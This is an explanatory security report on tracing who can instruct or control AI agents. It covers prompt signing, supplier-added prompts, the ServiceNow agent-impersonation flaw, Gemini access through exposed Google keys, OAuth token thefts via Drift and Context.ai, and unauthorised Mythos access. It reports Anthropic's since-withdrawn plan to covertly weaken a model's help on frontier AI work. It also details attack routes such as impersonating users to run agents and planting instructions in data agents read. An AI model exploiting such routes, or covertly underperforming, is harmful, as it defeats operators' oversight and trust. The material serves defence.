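The approver of a prompt can digitally sign it with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. If the text has changed since it was signed, the check fails. Developers can already sign a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but *Prompt Fencing* (2025) notes that this does not cover the prompts the model receives, and proposes signing their components separately. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) extends signing to chains of agents. Each prompt carries a reference to the prompt it came from and cannot gain permissions that the earlier prompt lacked.

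Signatures would have worked well in the Lilli case. An intruder who changed a prompt in the database could not have signed the new text if the key was stored elsewhere, and the application could have refused to load it. Signatures would have helped with Grok's May change only if the person responsible could not sign alone. In July they would have helped only if the host rejected unsigned additions and no program automatically signed whatever it had assembled. An old prompt keeps its valid signature, so the host must also check that the version is current.

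A signature proves who approved a text, but the text may still be wrong. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested signed lists of requirements that software had extracted from users' requests. Before the lists were signed, a filter compared the items with the original wording and dropped 10 of 149, seven because they were malformed and three because they misquoted the request. The paper recommends extracting requirements only from authenticated user input or having the user confirm the list before it is signed. It also notes that software cannot summarise a signed list, which is a problem for agents that shorten long contexts.

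Some operators send their requests through a relay, a service between the agent and the model, and whoever runs the relay can rewrite the instructions and the replies. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) places one small program beside the agent and another in front of the model. Each signs what it sends, so the other can detect a rewrite. This requires cooperation at the model's end, and the signatures do not protect against the model's supplier.

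Version history is simpler and helps an operator restore the last good prompt quickly. But it records only changes made through it. An edit directly in the live database leaves no entry, and a change like Grok's in July appears in the history of other code. ETSI's standard recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and any other configuration that affects how the system works, which is a better scope than the prompt file alone.

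### What the supplier changes

The operator can log a request only until it is sent to the supplier. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying it, and the model answered correctly. It did so again when Willison supplied a system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently adding text of its own. A date is harmless, but the supplier can add other instructions in the same way.

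Anthropic used that kind of access more controversially in June 2026. The documentation for its model Claude Fable 5, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), disclosed that the company would limit the model's help with building frontier AI models by modifying prompts, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying small amounts of fine-tuning, without notifying users. After an outcry, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It announced that it would instead visibly route such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give a reason through the API (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*), which would at least let operators record the change of model.

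Testing alone would probably not have exposed the hidden limits. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one affected request, and the tester would still have to notice that the answer was weaker than it should be. Most operators would have had no affected requests, because Anthropic expected such requests to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

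Regular tests work better for changes that affect ordinary work. The operator runs the same set of tasks every week and after each announced update, then compares the results with earlier ones. Even then, the cause can be hard to find. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The bug passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and the company needed more than a week to identify it. It also affected the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents, so an operator's agent could lose its earlier reasoning even though the operator had changed nothing.

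Publishing prompts gives outsiders a chance to notice changes, as they did with Grok in February 2025, but only changes to the published text. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers offered no transparency about their frontier systems' prompts. Anthropic's published prompts covered its own apps but not its API, while xAI's included text that it inserts before API requests.

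A published prompt can also differ from the one in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that a line xAI blamed for the July failure had never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. He had earlier studied the published prompts and suspected different lines. xAI updated them by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. The published prompt files would then match those in use, but text added by code would still be missing unless xAI published the assembled prompt.

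An operator can negotiate for more information than the public gets. A US government memo, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), allows federal agencies to ask vendors for system prompts and for any filters, prompts or fine-tuning that a reseller has added to another company's model. The hospital could ask its vendor for the same information.

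## Old interfaces and keys that gain control of new agents

Like the update to the wholesaler's delivery tool, a new AI feature can make a correct record false, even if the interface or key it is added to is years old. Suppose the hospital approved a connection five years ago that lets a messaging app pass patients' questions to a scripted chatbot, which could only give visiting hours and directions. The supplier later adds agents to the chatbot's platform, and a message over the old connection can now start one. An auditor who checked only that the connection had an owner and a reason would approve it again.

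In early 2026, security researchers published two real cases of this fault, one in a chatbot's interface and the other in keys on public web pages.

### ServiceNow: a chatbot interface that could start agents

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches a user's request to a "topic", a fixed workflow for one job such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Customers can use the Virtual Agent API to connect the chatbot to outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so that employees can do things like order a laptop without logging in to ServiceNow.

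AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* explains how this interface came to control agents. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, reported the flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow agents, so its claim that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found should be treated with some caution. But ServiceNow itself rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, where it is listed as CVE-2025-12420 (MITRE, 2026).

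The trouble began when ServiceNow extended the chatbot's interface to agents. Its Now Assist AI Agents application added connections that let other companies' agents send requests to ServiceNow's own through that interface. All outside programs use one address, and a "provider" record determines how the platform authenticates and translates each program's messages, so ServiceNow didn't have to build a new interface for each program. But the chatbot's scripts had limited what anyone could do through the interface, and agents don't follow such scripts.

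The new connections also identified outside programs by a fixed password, and ServiceNow had shipped the same password to every customer. Anyone who learned it could use it at any customer where the connections were active. The password alone gave few rights, because the platform still treated the sender as an unknown outsider.

The platform's new connections then identified each employee by email address alone, without a second proof such as a code from the employee's phone. A stranger with the shared password and an administrator's work email address, which is rarely secret, could therefore act as that administrator for the rest of the conversation.

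Costello thought the risk from these faults alone would have been fairly small. An impostor could message a human support worker in a colleague's name, which might help with a fraud, but the replies went to a fixed address that the impostor did not control.

An internal workflow made the flaw much more serious. ServiceNow's newer interface for outside agents required an account. It converted each request into the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue, where the workflow started the agent. A message sent through the older interface could call the same workflow without passing the account check. The workflow could run any active agent that the apparent user had permission to run, even if nobody had deployed it. Administrators generally believed that an agent could run outside testing only after someone had deployed it to a channel with the AI feature switched on. Customers had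 little chance of discovering the mistake, because ServiceNow prevented them from opening the workflow in its design tool.

Finally, the application came with a sample agent that managed records and could create them in any table, including those that hold user accounts and their roles. The agent had the same identifier at every customer. In a demonstration, Costello used it from outside, without a login, to create an account with administrator rights.

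ServiceNow had set the sample agent's tool to ask for confirmation before each change, but the agent asked in the same conversation the impostor was using, and the impostor could agree without seeing the question. An approval step protects an operator only if the approval request reaches the approver by a route that the person requesting the change doesn't control.

MITRE's entry credits Costello and confirms his main finding that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. It does not mention the shared password or the workflow, which come from Costello's account. He had to infer some of the workflow's steps because ServiceNow hides part of the code. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. This is only partly reassuring because the platform carried out an impostor's requests in the real user's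 name, which would make misuse hard to detect afterwards.

### What the fix left open

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after the report. It replaced the shared password, removed the sample agent and updated most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run their own copies had to install the update themselves. AppOmni and MITRE disagree on whether the first affected version of the agent application was 5.0.24 or 5.0.26, so these customers should check for the fixed versions, 5.1.18 and 5.2.19. The Virtual Agent API needs its own update, to 3.15.2 or 4.0.4.

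Costello calls these "point-in-time fixes". They closed the route used in the demonstration, but a customer's own connections may also match users by email address, and the customer's employees can build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. Costello doesn't report any change to the workflow, and still warns that an active agent may be open to abuse even if nobody has deployed it.

Costello first recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever a connection links an outside user to an account. This involves both changing the setting and making sure the script that links the accounts carries out the check. An inventory copied from the settings page could therefore list a protection that does not work. Costello also recommends reviewing each agent before it is deployed and regularly removing unused agents.

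A customer could hardly have known that others had the same password. But the sample agent and the new connections were both entries in the customer's own system. A customer who compared the lists of agents and providers from before and after installation would probably have found them, and could then have asked why a chatbot needed an agent that can write to any table.

### Google: public keys that began to open Gemini

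A Google API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request. For over a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps and Firebase, its platform for building apps, were not secret. Developers following the Maps instructions pasted the key into their web pages, where any visitor could read it. This was reasonable at the time, because Google used the key mainly to identify which customer's project to bill.

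Google's Gemini models accepted the same keys as Google Maps. Leon, a researcher at Truffle Security, describes a typical sequence in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. A developer puts a Maps key on a public page. Three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project to try out an idea, and the old key starts to work for Gemini too, without any warning from Google. Leon calls this privilege escalation rather than misconfiguration because the developer had followed Google's instructions and the key gained access to Gemini afterwards.

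According to Leon's audit steps, a key could reach Gemini only if it had no restrictions or if someone had put Gemini on its list of allowed services. Some accounts of the case, including the one in PPC Land, suggest instead that every key in the project gained access. New keys from Google's cloud console had no restrictions by default, and Firebase explains that such a key works for any API enabled in its project. Issuing an unrestricted key therefore also gave it access to any service that a colleague might enable later.

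Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 2.3 billion web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that could use Gemini. The owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The true number must have been higher, since the search covered only one crawl of public pages. PPC Land also reports that the security firm Quokka found more than 35,000 different Google keys in a scan of 250,000 mobile apps, though many of them may never have worked for Gemini.

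With a working key, a stranger could read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, use the models at the owner's expense, or use up the owner's quota so legitimate requests failed. Google classified the flaw as one that gives read access. Leon does not show anyone using a key to change what an existing agent does, so the case is better evidence of risks to data and money than of strangers taking control of agents. But the record-keeping fault is the same as at ServiceNow, because the owner's records still described the key as a harmless identifier after it had begun to work as a password.

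*Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a post by a developer called zanbezi, describes a project that was more than a year old and had only handled user logins. Shortly after the developer added a small AI feature, automated traffic began to run up charges. An €80 budget alert arrived a few hours late, when the charges had reached about €28,000, and the final bill exceeded €54,000. Google's support staff refused to reduce it because the requests had come from the developer's project. This is one person's account, but others in the same discussion describe similar bills, from about $3,500 to more than $67,000.

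### Google's response and the position now

Truffle Security reported the problem in November 2025, and Google replied four days later that the behaviour was intended. Google reclassified the report as a bug in December, after the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites. It also began blocking exposed keys from accessing Gemini. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Google changed the design of the keys about four months after publication.

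On 7 May 2026 Gemini began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant, and on 19 June, as Google announced, it stopped accepting any unrestricted keys. New keys from AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, are "authorization keys". Each belongs to a service account, so the owner can control its permissions, and works only for Gemini by default. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, points out that a thief could still run up a bill with a leaked authorization key, and recommends short-lived credentials instead for software that runs on a server.

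The June rule still accepts older keys that have Gemini on their list of allowed services. Some keys may list Gemini without anyone having chosen it. In May 2024 Firebase added restrictions to the keys it had created automatically, but to avoid breaking apps it allowed each key to use the Firebase services and any others the project had already enabled. If those included Gemini, a public key could have kept its access to Gemini even though the console now shows the key as restricted, so its owner has to check the list itself.

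Google planned to close this gap in September 2026 by rejecting all keys of the older type. It is unclear whether that has happened. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide updated on 29 November, still lists only unrestricted keys as rejected. Anyone who owns an older key can test whether it is rejected.

According to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026), Firebase was due to start rejecting apps' Gemini requests on 2 November unless they carried proof that they came from the genuine app, although developers could postpone this until 21 January 2027. Developers can still publish a Firebase key if it allows only Firebase services, but Firebase now tells them never to allow Gemini on a public key.

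### The older problem of forgotten versions

API security specialists knew about a related problem before companies began deploying agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, included "improper inventory management" in its 2023 list for APIs. *Improper Inventory Management*, a copy of the entry, describes intruders who get in through old versions that a company has left running without updates and with weaker security. A10 Networks adds that an old version often shares the live database with its replacement but lacks protections such as request limits. Wallarm sees this more as a process problem that leads to technical failures than as a technical flaw. Lilli's unauthenticated endpoints and the deprecated instructions that returned to Grok were similar failures.

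The ServiceNow flaw partly fits this pattern. The newer interface required an account, while the older one led to the same queue without that check. But ServiceNow still supported the older interface and customers used it every day, just as many of the exposed Maps keys were still in use for maps. A company could have listed all its API versions and keys, including these, and still noticed nothing wrong. It would also have needed to know what each one could currently reach, which depends on the systems behind the interface or key as much as on its own settings.

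### Testing what an old path reaches today

An operator can find such changes by testing its own interfaces and keys:

1. List every interface and key on any platform where AI features exist or could be enabled, including those that seem to have nothing to do with AI.
2. Beside each, write what somebody approved it for and what its settings allow now.
3. Send a harmless request to each AI service and agent that it should not reach, and confirm that the system refuses.
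4. Investigate every request that succeeds, then restrict or replace the key or close the route.
5. Repeat the comparison and the tests whenever someone enables an AI feature.

In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Yankulin recommends listing keys with Google Cloud's asset inventory, which can show all the keys in an organisation. AI Studio's page of keys is no substitute because, according to Google's documentation, it displays at most 100 keys, leaves out projects that nobody has imported, and shows only keys that are unrestricted or specific to Gemini. A key that allows both Maps and Gemini, one of the most important kinds to find, might not appear there.

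Yankulin also describes how to chart the number of requests each key makes to each service. A sudden rise can reveal a stolen key. But a chart of past use does not show everything a key can do, so it does not replace the third step.

The tests can be simple. To check a key, the tester can use it to ask the AI service for a list of its models, which reads no files and changes nothing. To check an interface, the tester needs a test agent that can only return a fixed sentence, and tries to start it first without a login and then from an ordinary employee's account. Both tests belong on systems the operator owns or has permission to test, and a test copy is safer than the live system.

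If the hospital has 12 interfaces and 30 agents on one platform, testing every pair takes 360 attempts, which a program can make overnight. Adding an agent later requires only 12 more tests, and adding an interface requires 30. A new workflow that can start agents could affect any of the 360 pairs, so the hospital should rerun the whole set after adding one.

Learning that somebody has enabled a feature may be harder than running the tests. In Leon's example, a colleague working on a prototype enabled it and had no reason to think about a map on the company's website. An operator can limit who may enable AI services and have each approval start the tests automatically. Suppliers also add features to products they host, sometimes without the customer doing anything, so the operator should also run the tests on a schedule.

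Preventing the problem is often easier. Yankulin recommends creating each key in a project with no other purpose, and DoiT suggests a separate project for Gemini keys. An empty project has no old keys that could gain access when a developer enables Gemini. This separation doesn't work for a platform like ServiceNow's, where the chatbot and the agents share one installation.

### "Inactive" and "not deployed" as claims to test

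ServiceNow's customers had reason to think that an undeployed agent could not run, but the workflow ran it anyway. Other inventory labels can be similarly misleading, so each needs its own test.

| Label in the records | How it could be wrong | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent not deployed | Some other workflow can start it | Try to start an undeployed test agent through each interface |
| Agent inactive | The setting hides the agent but does not stop it | Switch off a test agent and try the same routes |
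| Interface retired | A server still answers at the old address | Send a harmless request to that address from outside |
| Key restricted | The list of allowed services includes an AI service | Read the list, then ask the AI service for its models |
| Key deleted | Servers still accept it for a while | Repeat a harmless request until the system has refused it for some time |
| Second proof of identity required | The linking script skips the check | Try to link a test account without the proof |

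Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that deleted Google keys kept working for up to 23 minutes in ten trials by the security firm Aikido. Ten trials over two days cannot establish an upper limit, so a careful operator would monitor a stolen key for longer than 23 minutes after deleting it. Yankulin writes that an owner can restore a deleted key within 30 days, although deletion is permanent according to Firebase's documentation.

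Usage records can also make an active account look idle. Google notes that requests made with an authorization key do not appear in the usage figures for the service account behind it. An administrator who checked those figures for unused accounts could decide that the account was not needed, even if an agent was using it every minute. ServiceNow has a report that lists agents as "dormant" when nobody has used them for more than 90 days. These agents are good candidates for removal, but they can still run until someone switches them off.

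A refusal proves only that the system blocked the route the tester tried. Costello found the ServiceNow workflow by reading code that most customers would never look at, and a tester who used only the documented features would probably have missed it. The operator should therefore also ask the supplier which components can start an agent, and whether each one checks that the agent is active and deployed and that the requester has proved their identity.

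## Vendors and connected apps that hold access

An operator can test its own interfaces and keys, but other companies hold credentials for its systems too. A chatbot supplier may keep a token for the customer database, and an employee may have given a note-taking app a token for their work mailbox. The operator cannot see who at those companies uses the tokens, and may not know about every token.

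### How one application gets to act in another

Most of these tokens come from OAuth. For example, a nurse manager at the hospital might sign up for an AI scheduling assistant that needs access to the manager's work calendar.

1. The assistant sends the manager's browser to the platform that holds the calendar, with a list of the permissions it wants. These permissions are called scopes.
2. The manager logs in on the platform's own page, reads the list and agrees to it. This step is the consent. The assistant never receives the password.
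3. The platform issues a one-time code, which the assistant's server exchanges for two tokens. The access token opens the calendar for a short time, often about an hour. The refresh token lets the assistant obtain new access tokens.
4. The assistant attaches the access token to every request, and the platform checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.
5. When the access token expires, the assistant uses the refresh token to get another without involving the manager. This can go on for months.
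6. The manager or an administrator ends the arrangement by revoking the grant on the platform. The refresh token then stops working, though some platforms accept an existing access token until it expires.

Agarwal (2026) points out in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that the app stores these tokens on its own servers. Anyone who breaks into those servers may therefore find many customers' tokens at once.

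A scope usually limits the kind of data and action, not the individual records. Permission to read mail normally covers the whole mailbox.

A token can survive a password change. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that a token exists because a login has already succeeded, whereas a password is useless until somebody presents it at a login. A thief with a token therefore skips both the password and the second proof of identity. Only some platforms cancel certain tokens when the user changes their password, so an administrator should always revoke the grant as well. After thieves took tokens from a chatbot supplier in 2025, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, told the supplier's customers to change passwords and revoke grants.

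The manager's login record may show the day the manager consented and nothing afterwards. The assistant's later requests, if they are logged at all, are in the platform's log of connected apps. Requests from someone who stole the assistant's access would be listed there under the assistant's name. To catch the thief, an administrator would have to notice a familiar app connecting from a new address or copying far more data than usual. According to SecurityBrief UK, such connections often fall outside ordinary security monitoring.

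### Salesloft Drift: one supplier, hundreds of customers

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' Salesforce accounts, which contain sales and support records.

The Record's *Salesloft* reports the findings of Mandiant, a security firm that investigated for Salesloft. An intruder had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and stole customers' tokens. SpecterOps suggests that the intruder found keys to the cloud environment in the stored code, but calls its reconstruction partly speculative. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. Google analyst Austin Larsen told The Record that there were at least 700 victims.

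One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The intruder first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent much of the next two days learning what was there. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare later reconstructed all this from the remaining logs, but it began responding only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Salesloft had revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens three days earlier and posted a notice on its website, but Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own systems.

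Read access to support cases can expose credentials, because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into their requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder was mainly after such credentials, which could give access to other systems.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google then found that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token held by Drift as compromised. A customer whose inventory listed Drift only under Salesforce would not have known which other tokens to revoke.

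The intruder exploited the agent's outward access by using its tokens to read other systems. None of these accounts describes any change to what the chatbot told visitors. But if the tokens also allowed writing, the intruder could have added text to support cases to try to instruct any agent that read them.

### Context.ai and Vercel: an app without a contract

The breach of Vercel, a cloud platform, began with an AI tool connected to a work account. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, which made the tool. Context.ai explains in its *Security Update* (2026) that it launched a self-service office suite for consumers in June 2025, with agents that could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

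According to Vercel's incident bulletin (2026), an intruder who had broken into Context.ai used that access to take over a Vercel employee's Google account, and from there reached the employee's Vercel account and some internal systems. The intruder then decrypted environment variables, which are settings that customers store for their programs and often include passwords and API keys. The intruder could read only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply chain attack because it went through Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers.

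Context.ai detected an intruder in its cloud environment in March 2026. It hired forensic investigators, informed the one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down its office suite. In April it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Shutting down a product does not cancel copied tokens, which work until they expire or the platform that issued them revokes them.

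According to Vercel's bulletin, the company had already notified the first group of victims when a wider search of the logs turned up a small number of others. The search also found a few accounts that seemed to have been compromised separately. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. The bulletin does not explain how the company first noticed the intruder.

The two companies stress different causes. Context.ai notes that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions, while Vercel says the breach began at Context.ai and may have affected hundreds of its users across many organisations. Both can be right, because the intruder needed both the stolen token and the broad permissions. Neither company dates the original break-in. Trend Micro dates it to about February, but published timelines conflict.

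This also began as outward access. It could have become inward access for Vercel's customers if a stolen password opened a database of standing instructions like Lilli's. Deleting the project on Vercel would not help, as Vercel warns, because the stolen password would still open the database until the customer replaced the password.

### Claude Mythos Preview: outsiders in a vendor's environment

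In April 2026, Anthropic announced a limited test release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model the same day and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity.

One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew about partly through a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the security adviser Jeff Brown, who blamed a contractor, predictable addresses and shared credentials, and described the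 case as a basic supply-chain failure.

The case became public because a source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether the group had lost access, so the details of the method come mostly from the group's side.

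The group's members could instruct the model without Anthropic's authorisation. As far as anyone has reported, this was only in their own sessions, and nothing suggests that they could change the model for other users. Anthropic's records may well have listed the vendor correctly, but a record that names only a company cannot show whether people outside it are using its access. For that, Anthropic would have needed to verify each user's identity before the model answered.

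### Cathedral: in through the business software

Cathedral, a security start-up, announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents exploited flaws in business software from other companies. Anthropic said Cathedral had already tried for several days to break into Anthropic's software directly and failed. The 12-hour figure may therefore be accurate for the successful route but understate the total time spent.

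Cathedral lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the information its agents could reach. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

An Anthropic representative said that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (quoted in Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). That is better than Cloudflare did with Drift, though Anthropic may have missed some of the activity.

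The companies also disagree about conduct, though both accept that outsiders got in through software Anthropic had bought. Anthropic has a programme that pays researchers who find flaws, and it accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did, and of overstating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral's report was still a draft, and the company has a commercial interest in an impressive result. Nobody has named the software vendors or the flaws, so outsiders cannot judge how easily the same thing could happen elsewhere.

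This incident concerns access to internal data, and neither company reports that Cathedral could instruct a Claude model.

### Listing the grants

An operator can find most of its own OAuth connections with an export from each platform:

1. Export all app grants from every platform that issues them, such as those for mail, files, customer records, code and chat. Include grants that administrators made for the whole organisation and those that employees made for themselves.
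2. Match each app to a contract and to an employee who answers for it. Keep the apps that have neither on the list.
3. Rank the apps by what their scopes allow.
4. Ask each vendor who on its side can act through the connection.
5. Revoke the grants nobody can justify, and confirm that the platform now refuses the app's requests.

The platform's own list of access grants would have included Context.ai at Vercel, but a register compiled from contracts, even one the law requires, would have omitted it.

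For an inventory of instruction paths, the ranking might look like this at the hospital:

| Priority | What the app can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Change agents, accounts or permissions | Management tool with administrator rights |
| Second | Write to something an agent reads | Document app that can edit the guidance folder |
| Third | Read mail, files or records in bulk | Transcription app with access to whole mailboxes |
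| Last | Learn only a name and email address | Training site that uses the hospital's login |

A privacy officer would probably rank bulk reading higher. The Drift case supports ranking an app higher if the material it reads may contain passwords or keys. The number of users matters too, because an app that 300 employees have connected to may store 300 tokens in one place.

Reviewing the grants usually takes less work than the first export suggests. Suppose the hospital finds 2,400 grants to 160 apps, and 50 of the apps match a contract. Of the other 110 apps, 80 ask only for a name and email address. The remaining 30 have broader access and nobody responsible for them, so the hospital can start with those.

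The hospital should ask each vendor specific questions, such as how many of the vendor's staff can use the hospital's tokens or change its settings, where the vendor stores the tokens, which other companies can act through the connection, and how quickly the vendor would report a theft. A vendor without a contract has no duty to answer, which is a good reason to revoke its app's grant if the scopes are broad.

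The export also makes it faster to respond to future incidents. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app so that administrators elsewhere could look for it, and anyone with a current export can search for it in a minute. But the export does not show passwords or API keys that an employee has typed into an app, or agents that run on an employee's own machine under an existing login.

After the theft, Cloudflare took the more drastic step of disconnecting every outside application from Salesforce, then reconnected them one at a time with new credentials. This produces a very reliable list of connections, because a connection nobody remembers stays off. It also interrupts everyone's work, so an operator that isn't handling an incident might do it one platform at a time.

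### Blocking consent or reviewing it later

Administrators can let employees connect apps freely and review the grants afterwards, or block new grants until someone approves them. Blocking is safer for any scope that covers mail, files or administration, because revoking a token after a review does not recover data a thief has already copied. With a review every 90 days, a new grant goes unreviewed for 45 days on average. In Cloudflare's case, the intruder exported the data four and a half days after first getting in.

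If Vercel had blocked broad grants by default, the employee would have needed approval to give Context.ai those permissions. A review might also have caught the grant, depending on when the employee signed up, because the office suite had been available for about nine months before Context.ai found the intruder.

Blocking has drawbacks. If approval takes three weeks, some employees will copy the hospital's documents into a private account and use the app there, leaving the hospital with no grant to list or token to revoke. Administrators with a long queue of requests also tend to approve whatever arrives. And blocking doesn't help with apps like Drift, which customers had approved for good reasons and which became dangerous only when someone stole from the supplier.

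For most organisations, it seems best to let employees connect apps that ask only for a name and email address, and to require approval for anything broader, with an answer promised within a day or two. The operator still has to review old grants, because on some platforms a new block leaves existing grants in place. It should also review approved apps, because an app's refresh token may still work after the employee has stopped using the app.

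### Suppliers of suppliers

Even a perfect list of grants leaves out the companies that an organization's suppliers depend on. Context.ai's agents acted in users' applications through another company's service, which Context.ai does not name in its statement. The people who gained access to Mythos relied partly on information from a breach at Mercor. A hospital with 40 suppliers that each depend on ten others would have up to 400 more companies to examine, and it would have no contract with any of them.

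The hospital can ask its suppliers for the names of their own suppliers, and larger customers often get them. It usually cannot inspect those companies' systems or check who works there. It also cannot tell whether a supplier's answer is complete, because the supplier has the same difficulty checking its own suppliers. The inventory should therefore mark anything beyond the direct supplier as reported by that supplier and unverified.

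The hospital can't prevent a break-in at a company it has never heard of, so it has to limit the damage one could do to its own systems. It has three main ways to do this, and they work best together.

Contract terms are the cheapest safeguard. A contract can require the supplier to name its own suppliers, give notice before adding one, report a theft within a day and destroy its tokens when the work ends. A duty to report might have shortened the three days Salesloft took to warn Cloudflare after revoking the tokens, but it would not have prevented the theft, which had already happened. A supplier can also report only what it knows. In March, Context.ai could not have warned Vercel about stolen tokens, because it did not yet know that the intruder had taken them. An app that an employee signed up for alone has no negotiated terms.

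Customers can protect their tokens by holding the encryption keys themselves. The supplier stores the tokens only in encrypted form, and its software must call a key service run by the customer each time it needs one. A thief who copies the supplier's database gets no usable tokens, and the customer can cut off the supplier by disabling the key. However, an intruder who controls the supplier's live system can make the same calls, although the customer's key service would at least log them. Few small suppliers offer customer-held keys. A similar option is to run the supplier's software in the customer's own environment, as Context.ai's business customers did. Context.ai says the incident did not affect them.

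A scoped gateway is a program run by the customer that all of a supplier's requests must pass through. It allows only the requests the supplier needs, up to a set volume and from known addresses. For example, a website chatbot may need to create a contact record, but it rarely needs to export every support case. A gateway that blocked such exports would have refused the export of Cloudflare's data even with a valid token, as long as Cloudflare had also closed the direct route to Salesforce.

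Cloudflare recommends minimal permissions and restrictions on network addresses. The address rule has to be narrow, because the intruder's first visits to Cloudflare's account came from an address at Amazon Web Services, which also hosted Drift. A rule that admitted all of Amazon's addresses would have let the intruder in. Even a rule that admits only the supplier's exact address won't stop an intruder working from inside the supplier's own servers, because the address will match.

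Gateways take the most work, because someone must update the rules whenever the supplier's product changes. They are worth it for the connections in the first two rows of the hospital's table. For the rest, narrower scopes and a contract with a short reporting deadline may be enough. Gateways do little against prompt injection, because they filter a supplier's requests by type and cannot reliably detect malicious instructions in the text.

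## Finding agents and tool servers that nobody registered

An operator can trace who instructs an agent only if it knows the agent exists. An unregistered agent, often called a shadow agent, runs in an organisation but isn't listed in the organisation's inventory. For example, a pharmacist at the hospital might write a script that sends stock reports to a model and runs the commands the model returns. Anyone who can edit those reports can then instruct the script, and the hospital has no record of the script or of the people who can instruct it.

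### How common unregistered agents are

*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports on an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT had not known about, and half of that group had done so more than once. This result is weaker than the April announcement by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their environments. A company that found one small automation and registered it the same day would count toward the 82%, as would a company with dozens of agents still missing from its records.

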